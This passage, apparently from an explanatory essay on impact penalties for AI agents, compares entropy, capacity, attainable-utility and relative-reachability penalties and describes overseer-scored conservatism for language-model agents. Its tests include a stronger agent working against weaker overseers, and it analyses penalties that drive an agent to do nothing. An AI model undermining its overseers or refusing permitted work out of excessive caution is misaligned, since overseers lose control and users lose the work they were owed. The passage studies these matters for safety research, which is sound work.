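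A comparison that starts when somebody switches the agent on may miss the agent's impact if the agent replaces accidental damage with its own. Suppose the agent always stops the person who would knock over the vase one time in ten, but breaks the vase itself on one in nine of the other occasions. The vase still breaks a tenth of the time, so its overall probabilities are unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables guards against this if one of them records whether the person was about to hit the vase. The agent has then changed the probabilities of the combinations of that variable and the vase's state, and the formula penalises that change.

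Armstrong and Levinstein regard an AI's limited foresight as helpful because it brings the two probabilities closer together for effects the AI didn't intend. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a more capable agent foresees more of the consequences of its actions. It therefore has less randomness to average over, incurs larger penalties for ordinary actions, and has a stronger reason to do nothing. Because the agent needs foresight to avoid harm, they don't want to limit it and conclude instead that the penalty has to distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones. Krakovna also said in the AXRP interview that a useful impact measure probably has to depend on what people value.

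### Charging for lost noise

A designer might instead penalise any loss of variety, measured by the entropy of the outcome. Suppose a loose shutter bangs in the wind and is equally likely to be open or shut at any later moment. The agent has one chance to latch it shut, and afterwards nobody can reach it. Latching it lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0, so the agent incurs a 1-bit penalty, although nobody controlled the shutter before. For the same reason, the agent would incur a 1-bit penalty for putting up the full windbreak, even though this gives the person behind it 2 bits of control that she didn't have.

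The next table compares three penalties in this invented case. The attainable utility penalty uses two auxiliary functions, one that gives a reward of 1 if the shutter is open at the later moment and one that gives a reward of 1 if it is shut.

| Penalty on | Latching a loose shutter | Loosening a latched shutter |
|---|---|---|
| Lost entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Lost capacity | 0 bits | 0 bits |
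| Change in attainable utility | 1 | 1 |

The entropy penalty applies when the agent makes the world more orderly, but never when it makes the world more random. The attainable utility penalty doesn't separate control from chance either, since it penalises both actions even though nobody could steer the shutter in either case. This is easier to defend in an impact penalty than in a measure of somebody's options, because the agent did change how often the shutter is open, and somebody may have cared about that.

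Capacity correctly does not fall, since nobody lost any control, so a penalty on lost capacity does not register the change. Krakovna and colleagues also object that such a penalty can miss the loss of particular states. If an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, it swaps one set of reachable states for another of the same size. Empowerment may stay the same, in which case the agent would not be penalised for the states it made unreachable. Relative reachability measures each state separately, so it would penalise their loss.

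Chance can distort relative reachability too, depending on how one computes it. The formula uses the probability of reaching each state, but Krakovna and colleagues' program assumes a deterministic world and treats any transition that has occurred once as one the agent can repeat. In the switch room and the dice room, with one press allowed and the average taken over the sixteen places, the formula and the program give different answers about which way of moving the agent incurs the larger penalty.

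| | Exact formula | One visit counts as reachable |
|---|---|---|
| From the switch room to the dice room | 0.23 | 0 |
| From the dice room to the switch room | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The exact formula penalises the agent more for giving up four certain destinations than for giving up a small chance of reaching twelve others. Once all sixteen results of the die have come up, the program penalises the second loss more. The shortcut is sound in deterministic worlds, such as those with the sushi and the rescued vase.

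### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent successors apply similar ideas to agents that write code or use software tools. Some depend only on the type of action. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse and a widely used protocol that lets providers mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) stays closer to attainable utility preservation. Several overseers, which may be smaller models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between those scores and the overseers' scores for a cautious default action. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers could restrain a stronger agent that was working against them.

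After each step, the method adjusts the weight of the penalty according to what happened:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the rate of losses the designer will accept and η sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty itself compares scores given in advance, but the adjustment depends on realised losses, and these include bad luck. Suppose something goes wrong on 5 per cent of steps whatever the agent does, each time with a loss of 1, and the designer has set α at 2 per cent. Then λ rises by an average of 0.03η per step without limit. The agent ends up taking only the default action, and losses stay at 5 per cent. Overman and Bayati's guarantee depends on sufficiently cautious behaviour being able to keep losses low, so the designer first has to find out how often things go wrong when the agent takes only the default action.
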